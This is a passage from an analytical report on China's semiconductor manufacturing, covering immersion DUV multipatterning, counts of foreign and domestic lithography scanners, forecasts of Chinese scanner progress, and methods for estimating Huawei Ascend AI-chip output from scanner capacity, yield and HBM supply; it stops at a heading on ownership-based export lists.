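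Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT lost a significant share of their chips to defects because they used domestic tools, but continued the trials. The Chinese government wants fabs to use more domestic tools, with a target of 70% for older processes by 2027, according to TrendForce (2026).

Foreign companies could sell more chipmaking tools in China even as their share of the market falls. TrendForce (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on fab tools in China will reach $60.7 billion in 2028. If the domestic share rises steadily towards Yole's 39%, it would be about 33% that year, and foreign companies would still sell about $41 billion in tools, compared with $36 billion in 2025. They would have more records than before, but those records would cover a smaller part of Chinese capacity.

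### How immersion DUV makes 7-nanometre-class chips

Despite the name, nothing on a 7-nanometre chip has to be 7 nanometres wide. The finest lines on such a chip repeat roughly every 40 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines cannot print lines that close together in a single exposure, because the wavelength of the light sets a limit:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

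These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In air, NA reaches about 0.93, so the half-pitch is at least 52 nanometres. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises NA to 1.35, which reduces the limit to about 36 nanometres, so the lines can repeat every 72 nanometres at best. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in one exposure.

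Fabs without EUV get around the limit by printing one layer in several rounds. In the simplest method, the fab splits the pattern between two masks (the stencils that carry the circuit design). It prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps.

Another method gets extra lines from a single exposure. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, a deposition machine coats their sides, and an etcher removes the original lines, leaving two thinner lines of coating in place of each one. Repeating the process turns two lines into four, so engineers call it self-aligned quadruple patterning. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei has filed patents on this technique. The fab still needs further exposures to cut the lines into a circuit, but much of the work moves to deposition and etching machines,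 where Chinese toolmakers are strongest.

Every extra round takes time and adds to the risk of misaligning the pattern or damaging the wafer. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) quotes an analyst who expects more alignment errors and defects than with EUV, and lower yields. The Hindustan Times reports an industry estimate that advanced chips made this way have a yield of about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Yield also depends on chip size, so 40% is only a rough guide.

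Repeated exposures and low yields multiply the scanner time needed per working chip. ASML's best immersion machine can expose 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs three exposures, the same machine finishes 110 wafers an hour. If only 40% of the chips work, the fab also needs twice as many wafers as it would at 80%. That layer therefore takes six times as much scanner time per working chip as it would with one exposure and an 80% yield. Most layers have coarser patterns and need only one exposure, so the increase for the whole chip is smaller.

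The method also has a limit. David Dai of Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. SMIC has been trying to make 5-nanometre chips with immersion machines but apparently doesn't yet have a workable yield, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). Making more AI chips therefore mostly requires more scanner hours, from new machines or better use of existing ones.

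### How many foreign scanners are in China?

Published counts of ASML machines in China range from a few hundred to about 1,400, mostly because they count different things. The higher figure comes from ASML's head of China, Shen Bo, who told TMTPost (2023) that ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 "lithography and metrology machines" in the country by the end of 2023. Metrology machines measure wafers but don't print patterns on them. His count also includes every kind of lithography machine, and ASML has been delivering to China since 1988.

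A mistranslation of the same interview produced another number, which is still in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, although the article now corrects the error. ASML doesn't publish how many of the 1,400 are scanners.

The Hindustan Times reports an estimate of 340 or more DUV machines in Chinese fabs, over twice as many as they had when 2023 ended. It doesn't say who made the estimate or whether it includes dry machines as well as immersion ones. The estimate seems to cover only immersion machines, because it implies that China had fewer than 170 at the end of 2023, less than one in eight of the systems Shen counted. That would be surprisingly few if it included all the dry DUV machines ASML has sold there over the decades.

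AI Futures Project gives a third figure of about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024, which also fits better if it counts only immersion machines. A reasonable estimate is that China has somewhat over 300 foreign immersion scanners, but no public count confirms this. Many of them make memory or 28-nanometre chips, so the number available for AI processors is much smaller.

### New machines and the three-year stockpile

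China's purchases from ASML rose sharply before controls tightened. The Hindustan Times reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales went from about 15% in 2022 to about 40% in 2024. That share then fell to 33% in 2025 and about 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Dutch controls have stopped sales of the better immersion models to China, though Chinese fabs can still get an older one, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometre chips. Some Chinese fabs had also bought machines early, and other customers have been buying far more expensive EUV machines, which lowers China's share of the total. Domestic scanners can't explain the fall, since hardly any exist.

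In September 2026 several outlets reported that Chinese chipmakers had a three-year stockpile of scanners. *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, in Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), includes the claim in its summary of a Financial Times investigation. That investigation, by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, cited several people familiar with the matter, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026).

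Two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, reportedly have enough ASML DUV machines for three years of expansion. This claim is about those two companies, not China as a whole, and how long the machines last depends on how fast the companies grow. CXMT's stock could matter for AI because HBM is made from DRAM, the type of memory CXMT produces. The report doesn't cover how many spare scanners SMIC has for making AI processors.

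The claim is plausible. A Japanese toolmaker's executive told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that Chinese customers were buying more than they needed. ASML's sales records don't show when a fab takes a scanner out of storage. Chip output could rise for several years after recorded imports fall.

### Servicing, spare parts and software

Even if a fab stopped buying foreign scanners, it would still need help with the ones it has. ASML earned €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026. The company is upgrading a repair centre in Beijing, according to the South China Morning Post. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban servicing as well as sales.

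Chinese fabs already have less access to spare parts than to engineers. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company can service most of its tools in China but can't freely use US spare parts. Chinese fabs have prepared for a full cut-off by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market to keep older ASML machines running. When ASML doesn't carry out a repair, its staff also miss a chance to see how heavily the fab uses the machine.

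Chinese fabs also depend on foreign software, which the market shares above don't measure. A scanner needs software to line up each layer with the one below. Fabs also use programs that adjust the pattern on the mask to correct for the way light blurs fine shapes. They can keep using the versions they have, but may struggle to get updates or fixes. Chinese companies are also learning from foreign machines while the machines still work. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the data and settings from their foreign tools with local toolmakers, who use them to tune their own.

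### China's own scanners

DUV covers several kinds of machine, and only immersion machines are useful for making advanced AI chips. News reports about "a Chinese DUV machine" often don't distinguish between them.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | Chinese progress |
|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | in regular sale, mostly for packaging |
| Krypton fluoride (KrF) | 248 nm | some sales in the early 2010s; a government order in December 2025 |
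| Argon fluoride, dry | 193 nm | a 90-nanometre-class machine with few or no sales |
| Argon fluoride, immersion | 193 nm, through water | small numbers in testing |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | a laboratory prototype that makes light but no chips |

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a state-backed company set up in 2002, made most of the progress in the first three rows. Its best-known product, the SSA600, is a dry machine. Tom's Hardware reports that it was in mass production by May 2025, while AI Futures Project finds that it has had no commercial sales since the 2011 prototype. They could both be right if SMEE can build the machine but fabs don't want it. An executive told Nikkei Asia that one SMEE scanner still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's fab. Sales of the SSA600 would reveal little about AI chips anyway.

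SMEE has also been developing the SSA800, an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips. The company said at a 2026 trade fair that the machine was in the final stage of customer validation, according to a post on a Chinese finance site cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in August that no fab had deployed it. The government's December 2025 order was for a much simpler KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nanometres.

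A newer company, Yuliangsheng, seems to have moved faster. It was founded in 2022 and is an offshoot of the toolmaker SiCarrier, which has close ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool* reports that the machine has been compared to ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 model, and notes that the tests might not yet have involved real chips. A year later, SMIC was still trying the machine on less complex chips, according to TrendForce.

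In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two sources, that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun manufacturing immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin (2026), citing one source in a Reuters report, identified it as Shanghai Aishengna, which has two state-owned shareholders and registered capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion). Aishengna had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

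The Financial Times investigation in September reported a higher target of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026. The two companies overlap, so adding the five and the 12 may count the same machines twice. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025, so all of these plans are small by comparison.

These scanners also contain foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that delays at Japanese suppliers have limited 2026 output to about five machines. Yuliangsheng's machine reportedly has projection lenses from Zeiss, but Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People in the industry suggested the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market.

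A foreign part helps trackers only if its maker knows where it went. If the lenses did come from old ASML machines, Zeiss has a record of selling them to ASML and ASML has a record of delivering the scanners, but neither knows that the lenses are now in a Chinese prototype. The Japanese suppliers would know more about where their parts went, provided they sold directly to the toolmaker and not to an intermediary. Huawei is investing in Chinese makers of lenses and light sources to end the dependence on foreign parts.

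### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen, coordinated by Huawei, had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and from second-hand markets, and a team of about 100 recent graduates took components apart to copy them.

Producing EUV light is an early step. Mirrors have to carry it to the wafer without distorting the pattern, and Chinese optics were still well behind Zeiss's in accuracy and consistency, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The light also has to be bright enough to expose wafers quickly. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines, Tom's Hardware reports. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers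 didn't use the technology for commercial production until 2019.

The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to a copy of the Reuters report posted on the forum SemiWiki. Even if the machine produced a few working chips in 2030, mass production would still be far off.

### When might domestic scanners replace ASML's?

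AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips would reach large-scale commercial use. It measured how long ASML and the wider industry took to make similar progress and added that time to a Chinese starting date. One method starts from when China's industry began work on the technology, and the other matches China's latest machine to an ASML machine of similar quality.

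| Milestone and method | Time the original took | Chinese starting date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, by industry | 30 years (1988–2018) | 2002, SMEE begins | 2032 |
| | 27 years (1991–2018) | 2011, SMEE's first KrF machine | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, by product | 8 years (2007–2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
| | 11 years (2007–2018) | 2025, the same prototype | 2036 |
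| EUV, by industry | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| | 23 years (1997–2020) | 2021, Huawei's larger effort | 2044 |
| EUV, by product | 12 years (2008–2020) | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| | 14 years (2006–2020) | 2025, the same prototype | 2039 |

The midpoints for immersion DUV are around 2035. For EUV they are 2038 and 2041, and the forecasters suggest the late 2030s as an anchor. They present these dates as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence.

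These forecasts are weak because they rely almost entirely on ASML's history. ASML had to invent much of what China can now copy, and it developed its tools only as fast as its customers were willing to pay for. If Chinese engineers needed only half as long as ASML did from 2007, the product method would give 2029 to 2031 for immersion DUV. Stolen designs, former ASML staff and help from AI could all shorten the work.

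Other factors would lengthen the timeline. China's parts suppliers have far less experience than Zeiss had, and SMIC is a weaker partner for testing than TSMC was. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) for krypton fluoride and argon fluoride machines, so a fully Chinese scanner could still depend on Japanese chemicals. Expert guesses vary widely. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, while Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that fully domestic DUV machines would arrive by 2030.

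The report of mass production came a month after this forecast but doesn't contradict it, because the two describe different milestones. Aishengna has reportedly begun mass-producing scanners, while the forecast concerns fabs that use such scanners to make 7-nanometre chips in large volumes. Aishengna's machine prints 28-nanometre-class patterns in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres only with multiple patterning. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's models, and the first deliveries are for validation.

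The news is relevant to the forecast's product method. AI Futures Project judged that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about where ASML had been in 2007, two years before ASML shipped the NXT:1950i. On that schedule, a Chinese equivalent would have been due in 2027. If Aishengna's machines are equivalent, China is about a year early, and the estimate for immersion DUV would move to between 2032 and 2035. The estimate wouldn't need to change if the five machines are better described as test models.

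Trackers may need to worry about domestic machines sooner than either date implies. A company that has to make a profit will use an ASML scanner wherever it can get one, but a state that accepts high costs could run a few lines on slow, unreliable domestic machines well before they are ready for general use. Five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 would equal about 7% of the estimated 340 foreign ones by number, and less by output. ASML's records would still cover most of China's immersion capacity, but these machines would be the first part of it that ASML had no part in selling.

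Production wafers made on a domestic scanner at SMIC, with published speed and yield figures, would be good evidence of progress. AI Futures Project would also give more weight to SMIC using many such machines than to any announcement by SMEE. But SMIC has little reason to publish those figures, and Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, so outsiders could learn of a successful machine long after it entered service.

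## How can outsiders estimate chip output, and what does a domestic tool hide?

Foreign toolmakers' records show how many scanners they sold to a fab, which gives a rough upper limit on its output because each scanner can expose only so many wafers an hour. Even for a fab that uses only ASML scanners, analysts have to guess figures that toolmakers don't have, such as the yield and the share of wafers that carry AI chips. If the fab uses Chinese scanners, they have to guess the number of scanners as well.

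### The records a foreign tool leaves behind

When a Chinese fab buys a controlled scanner from abroad, the exporter has to tell its government who the buyer is and what the machine is for. Customs officers in both countries log the shipment. The toolmaker books the revenue, sends engineers to service the machine and supplies spare parts. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank.

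| Record | Who has it | What it shows | If the tool is Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The exporter's government | Buyer, model and declared use | No record |
| Customs entry | Both governments; the public sees only totals | Date, value and type of machine | No record, except for imported parts |
| Company accounts | Anyone, if the toolmaker is listed | Sales by country, not by fab | Some, if the Chinese toolmaker is listed |
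| Service visits | The toolmaker | Where the machine is and how heavily the fab uses it | Only the Chinese toolmaker knows |
| Orders for parts | The toolmaker and its suppliers | Wear, and so roughly the hours of use | Only Chinese firms know, unless the part is foreign |

Governments routinely receive the licence application and customs entry for an exported machine, but they see the supplier's service logs and parts orders only if they demand them. The logs and orders are often more useful, because a licence describes only the machine's intended destination and the buyer's stated use.

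Those details can go out of date quickly. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from another Washington think tank, describes two Chinese chip companies, SiEn and Pensun, that bought American etching, deposition and inspection tools. The companies told the sellers they would only make chips less advanced than 14 nanometres, and denied any link to Huawei. Industry sources told CSIS that the companies resold some of the equipment unused, and that by early 2025 it was at SMIC's most advanced fab. The American sellers often hadn't needed a licence.

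*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) also alleges that SMIC said it was buying tools for 28-nanometre production, then used them for 7-nanometre production. If so, foreign records would still give the right number of machines in China, but the wrong number on advanced lines.

Toolmakers also differ in how much they disclose about their sales. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond chips together, reports its Chinese sales every quarter. Epoch AI, a research institute, used those reports in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. EV Group, which makes a related type of bonding machine, is privately owned and publishes no sales figures.

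### From scanners to wafers

The upper limit on a fab's output comes from a simple formula:

wafers a month = scanners × wafers an hour × hours × effective use ÷ exposures per wafer

As an illustration, suppose a fab has ten scanners that can each expose 250 wafers an hour. If the scanners spend 60% of a 720-hour month exposing wafers at full speed, they complete 1.08 million exposures. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the fab can finish 27,000 wafers a month.

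Patel, Ahmad and Xie did a similar calculation for SMIC's first 7-nanometre fab, using rumours that it would have 15 immersion scanners. They halved ASML's advertised speed of 330 exposures an hour to 165, assumed 60 exposures per wafer, and estimated an output of about 30,000 wafers a month.

With those inputs, the formula gives 29,700, but only if the scanners never stop. At 60% use, it gives about 18,000. But Patel, Ahmad and Xie thought that only about 40 of the 60 layers needed the best machines. With 40 exposures and 60% use, the result rises to about 27,000. Reasonable assumptions can change the result by half, even for the same number of scanners.

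The American Enterprise Institute started from ASML's worldwide sales instead. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and about 70% of its immersion sales were to Chinese buyers, which suggests that they bought about 90. Each machine could make up to 2.4 million exposures a year. The institute concludes that together they could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers.

That figure looks high. According to the same report, a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need two to four exposures each. If the immersion scanners did all of this, they could finish only about 2 million wafers a year, even with no downtime. The higher figure is possible if fabs print the coarser layers on simpler machines, as they commonly do. But many of the 90 scanners went to fabs that make memory or 28-nanometre chips, so the calculation gives an upper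 limit for the whole Chinese industry and is of little use for estimating AI chip output.

Shortages of tools other than scanners may limit a fab's output. In late 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced fabs. SMIC had planned to split that capacity evenly, giving the more advanced fab about 42,500. But SMIC was making about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process, because it was short of American etching, deposition, inspection and measuring tools. An analyst who counted only scanners would have estimated about twice the actual output.

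This makes domestic tools a problem for trackers well before China has a good scanner of its own. Etching and deposition are among the areas where Chinese toolmakers have gained most. If a fab has spare ASML scanners but too few etchers, Chinese etchers could raise its output without any new foreign sale. ASML's engineers might notice that the scanners were busier, but a government with only export licence data would see no change.

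### From wafers to AI chips

Fabs cut each wafer into separate pieces of silicon, called dies. Some AI chips contain one processor die and others join two in a single package. The second half of the calculation is:

AI chips a month = wafers × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

If a quarter of the 27,000 wafers in the example carry AI chips, the fab makes 6,750 AI-chip wafers a month. At 60 dies each, they hold 405,000 dies, of which 162,000 work if the yield is 40%. With two dies per chip, the fab produces 81,000 AI chips a month.

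CSIS has published better inputs for estimating output of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which joins two dies of about 666 square millimetres each. It estimates that about 80 dies fit on a wafer and that about 16 of them work fully, a yield of 20%. Those 16 dies make eight chips, but only about 75% survive packaging, which joins the dies and memory, so each wafer produces about six working 910Cs.

CSIS gives no figure for the AI share, so the table keeps the illustrative 25%. The table also includes a 40% yield, which the Financial Times reported in February 2025 but CSIS's sources dispute. The figure of 50,000 wafers a month was SMIC's target for the end of 2025.

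| 7-nanometre wafers a month | Yield | 910Cs a month | 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 30,000 | 360,000 |
| 20,000 | 40% | 60,000 | 720,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 75,000 | 900,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |

The highest result is five times the lowest, and the AI share is the same in every row.

A new chip design can also change the result without new tools. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. About 140 of these fit on a wafer, by the usual geometric approximation. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random at the rate that gives a 20% yield for the 910C's dies, about 38% of the smaller dies would work, giving about 54 good dies per wafer instead of 16.

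The same wafers would therefore produce more than three times as many chips. Computing power would only about double, because Epoch AI rates a 950 at roughly half an H100, while its totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100. The real gain could be smaller, since SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process that may have more defects. An analyst who kept using the old die size would still badly underestimate the number of chips, even with a perfect count of scanners.

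### Which unknown matters most?

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling either the yield or the AI share doubles the output, from 81,000 chips to 162,000 in the example. The input with the widest range of plausible values therefore adds the most uncertainty to the estimate.

Published yield estimates differ by about a factor of two. CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have counted chips that work with reduced performance. Older evidence is consistent with that explanation. Chinese sources told Patel, Ahmad and Xie in 2023 that SMIC's process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, which would leave about 39% of Ascend-sized dies free of defects. Some of those could still fail speed or power tests. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* attributes a more recent estimate of 26% to the Center for a New American Security.

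Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity around 2025 range from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, partly because SMIC was expanding and the estimates are for different dates. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecasts 45,000 by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000.

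SMIC's own figures provide a loose check on estimates of its advanced production. It reported total capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. That increase equals about 44,000 twelve-inch wafers a month. If advanced production grew by more than that, either SMIC converted older lines or the growth was in fabs it doesn't include in its total.

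The AI share is much harder to estimate. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues thought that less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity could be enough for more than a million dies. In principle SMIC could use all of it for Ascends, although CSIS considers this unlikely because Huawei also needs the process for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment. The plausible range covers more than a factor of ten. SMIC can also change the share without buying any tools. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues point out that Huawei could make fewer phone processors without causing a shortage in China, because other Chinese phone makers still get theirs from TSMC.

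Phone sales could narrow the range. Epoch AI lists one Huawei phone processor at 137 square millimetres, so about 460 fit on a wafer. CSIS puts SMIC's yield for such chips at 50–70%. If Huawei sold 40 million phones a year with this processor, making the chips would take about 12,000 wafers a month. A fab producing 20,000 wafers a month would then have about 8,000 left for Ascends and everything else. The 40 million is illustrative, but outsiders can estimate phone sales far more easily than what SMIC is making.

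A few domestic scanners make little difference compared with these unknowns. Five uncounted machines at half the speed of ASML's would add the equivalent of 2.5 ASML scanners to the ten in the example. That would raise output by 25%, to about 101,000 chips a month, a smaller change than the error from using the wrong published yield.

The number of domestic scanners could grow, though, and the state could put them all in one fab. If the 25 or so immersion machines that Aishengna planned for 2026 and 2027 all went to the ten-scanner fab and ran at half speed, they would add 125% to its scanner capacity. This is close to a worst case, since the first machines are for testing. But yield and the AI share of a fab's output can't exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of scanners has no such limit once foreign sales records no longer cover them.

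### Memory as a limit and a cross-check

HBM sets a separate limit on AI chips. A 910C needs eight stacks, so a year's supply of stacks divided by eight is the most 910Cs Huawei could make that year. Packaging capacity also sets a limit. Actual output is the lowest of the three figures.

In the example, 81,000 chips a month would need 648,000 HBM stacks, or about 7.8 million a year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or at most 25,000 a month. HBM would then limit output far more than processor production would, so neither a better yield nor five hidden scanners would produce more finished chips. The scanners would raise output only once the fab had more than eight stacks for every processor it could make.

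Huawei got around the limit for a while with foreign memory. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in December 2024, after the US announced controls but before they took full effect. Analysts can use foreign suppliers' shipments like these to cross-check chip output. Even without knowing SMIC's yield, an analyst could be fairly confident that Huawei couldn't build 5 million 910Cs from that stock.

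The number of stacks left is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million and subtracts those it had already used, allowing for packaging losses. The remainder would be enough for about 280,000 910Cs in 2026. The same method gives about 540,000 if Huawei got all of the stacks and about 150,000 if it got 70%. The estimate varies this much because it depends on a fairly small difference between two large numbers, neither of which Huawei publishes.

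Estimates of smuggled memory are even less certain. Epoch AI examined the monthly revenue published by CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied restricted HBM to China. It treated revenue above their normal level as smuggling and converted it into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, and other business could also explain a rise in revenue. No comparable method exists for a smuggler that doesn't publish accounts.

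No foreign company sells Chinese memory, but CXMT publishes its results. It reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, more than seven times the figure a year earlier. Global Times reports that CXMT's president attributed the quarter's increase partly to higher memory prices. Because CXMT's revenue depends so much on prices, it is a poor measure of how many wafers the company made, let alone how many became HBM.

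Analysts also have to decide when new memory capacity turns into finished chips. Epoch AI uses figures in which CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It treats these as year-end rates rather than annual averages and assumes five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by three quarters.

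Huawei has since found a way to make some AI chips without HBM. Its Ascend 950PR appears to use a slower, more common type of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei sells it for the part of running an AI model that depends least on fast memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 shows how much this changes:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
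|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Foreign HBM accounts for only 510,000 of these 1.5 million chips, or about a third. Even perfect records from Samsung and SK Hynix would therefore miss most of the chips Huawei produces. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 has only four HBM stacks, half as many as a 910C, so the same number of stacks can supply twice as many chips.

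### How did estimates of Huawei's output compare with shipments?

The US government's public estimate of Huawei's 2025 chip output was much too low as a guide to shipments. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department under secretary, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The market research firm IDC later put Huawei's shipments for the year at about 812,000 AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

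Nvidia gave US officials a much higher figure, 1 million, while asking for permission to sell more chips to China. It also estimated that Huawei had sold 200,000 to 450,000 chips in 2024, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026).

| Estimate for 2025 | Huawei AI chips | Difference from IDC |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | at least 75% too low |
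| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 1% too low |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 1,000,000 | 23% too high |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1% too low |

The two closest estimates deserve only moderate credit. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues published theirs two-thirds of the way through the year, and Epoch AI published after the year ended. IDC's figure isn't an audited count, and these firms may rely on some of the same industry contacts. Kessler and Nvidia were also arguing for a position, since a low number suggested that export controls were working and a high one suggested that they were only helping Huawei.

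Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips a year was plausible as an estimate of what SMIC could make, although Patel, Kourabi and colleagues considered it far too low. With CSIS's inputs, SMIC would make that many 910Cs if it used about 14% of its 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips. Kessler spoke of "production capacity", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. It is unclear whether he included chips that Huawei could assemble from dies it already had.

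Huawei had a large stock of dies that TSMC had made before the United States cut off that supply. In SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs. CSIS's sources said more than 2 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips contained roughly 2 million dies, but Huawei would have needed about 2.6 million if a quarter of the packages failed.

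The TSMC stock could therefore have supplied almost everything Huawei shipped in those two years, though Huawei also used some SMIC dies. Outsiders can't tell from the 2025 shipments whether SMIC's yield was 20% or 40%, or how many wafers it made, so an accurate shipment forecast isn't evidence that the forecaster had those figures right.

Confusing dies with chips causes errors of up to a factor of two. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. At two dies each, the 910Cs alone would use 1.2 million of those dies. A reader who mistook the 1.6 million dies for chips would think Huawei planned to make a million more chips than the 910C figure suggests.

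Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 Ascend output varied with the assumed supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected about 300,000 chips if Huawei got no more foreign HBM, and more than 5 million if HBM were not a limit. According to IDC data reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap*, Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of the year alone.

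Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had ruled out smuggling in that forecast, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading AI models. Their figure for how many chips Chinese HBM could support, 250,000 to 300,000, is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. But they wrongly assumed that nearly every Ascend would need HBM, and better records of SMIC's scanners wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

Huawei could still reach Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026, but it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. Tom's Hardware reported in May that full-scale shipments of the 950PR would begin in the second half, which would help.

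Even the final count will depend on which chips are included. DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end AI accelerators for cloud data centres in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC's total for Chinese companies that year was 1.65 million. DIGITIMES's narrower definition probably explains much of the gap. An analyst who compared one firm's forecast with the other's shipment figures could therefore find an error of more than 80% even if both firms had counted correctly.

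## Can ownership-based lists keep up with state-backed chip factories?

Estimates of chip output start from the tools in a fab, so they are wrong when one company buys a tool and another uses it. Many US export controls have the same weakness because they apply only to listed companies. A state-backed chipmaker can register a new company quickly, while the US government has to find that company, gather evidence against it and publish its name.

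### How a listing works and what it misses

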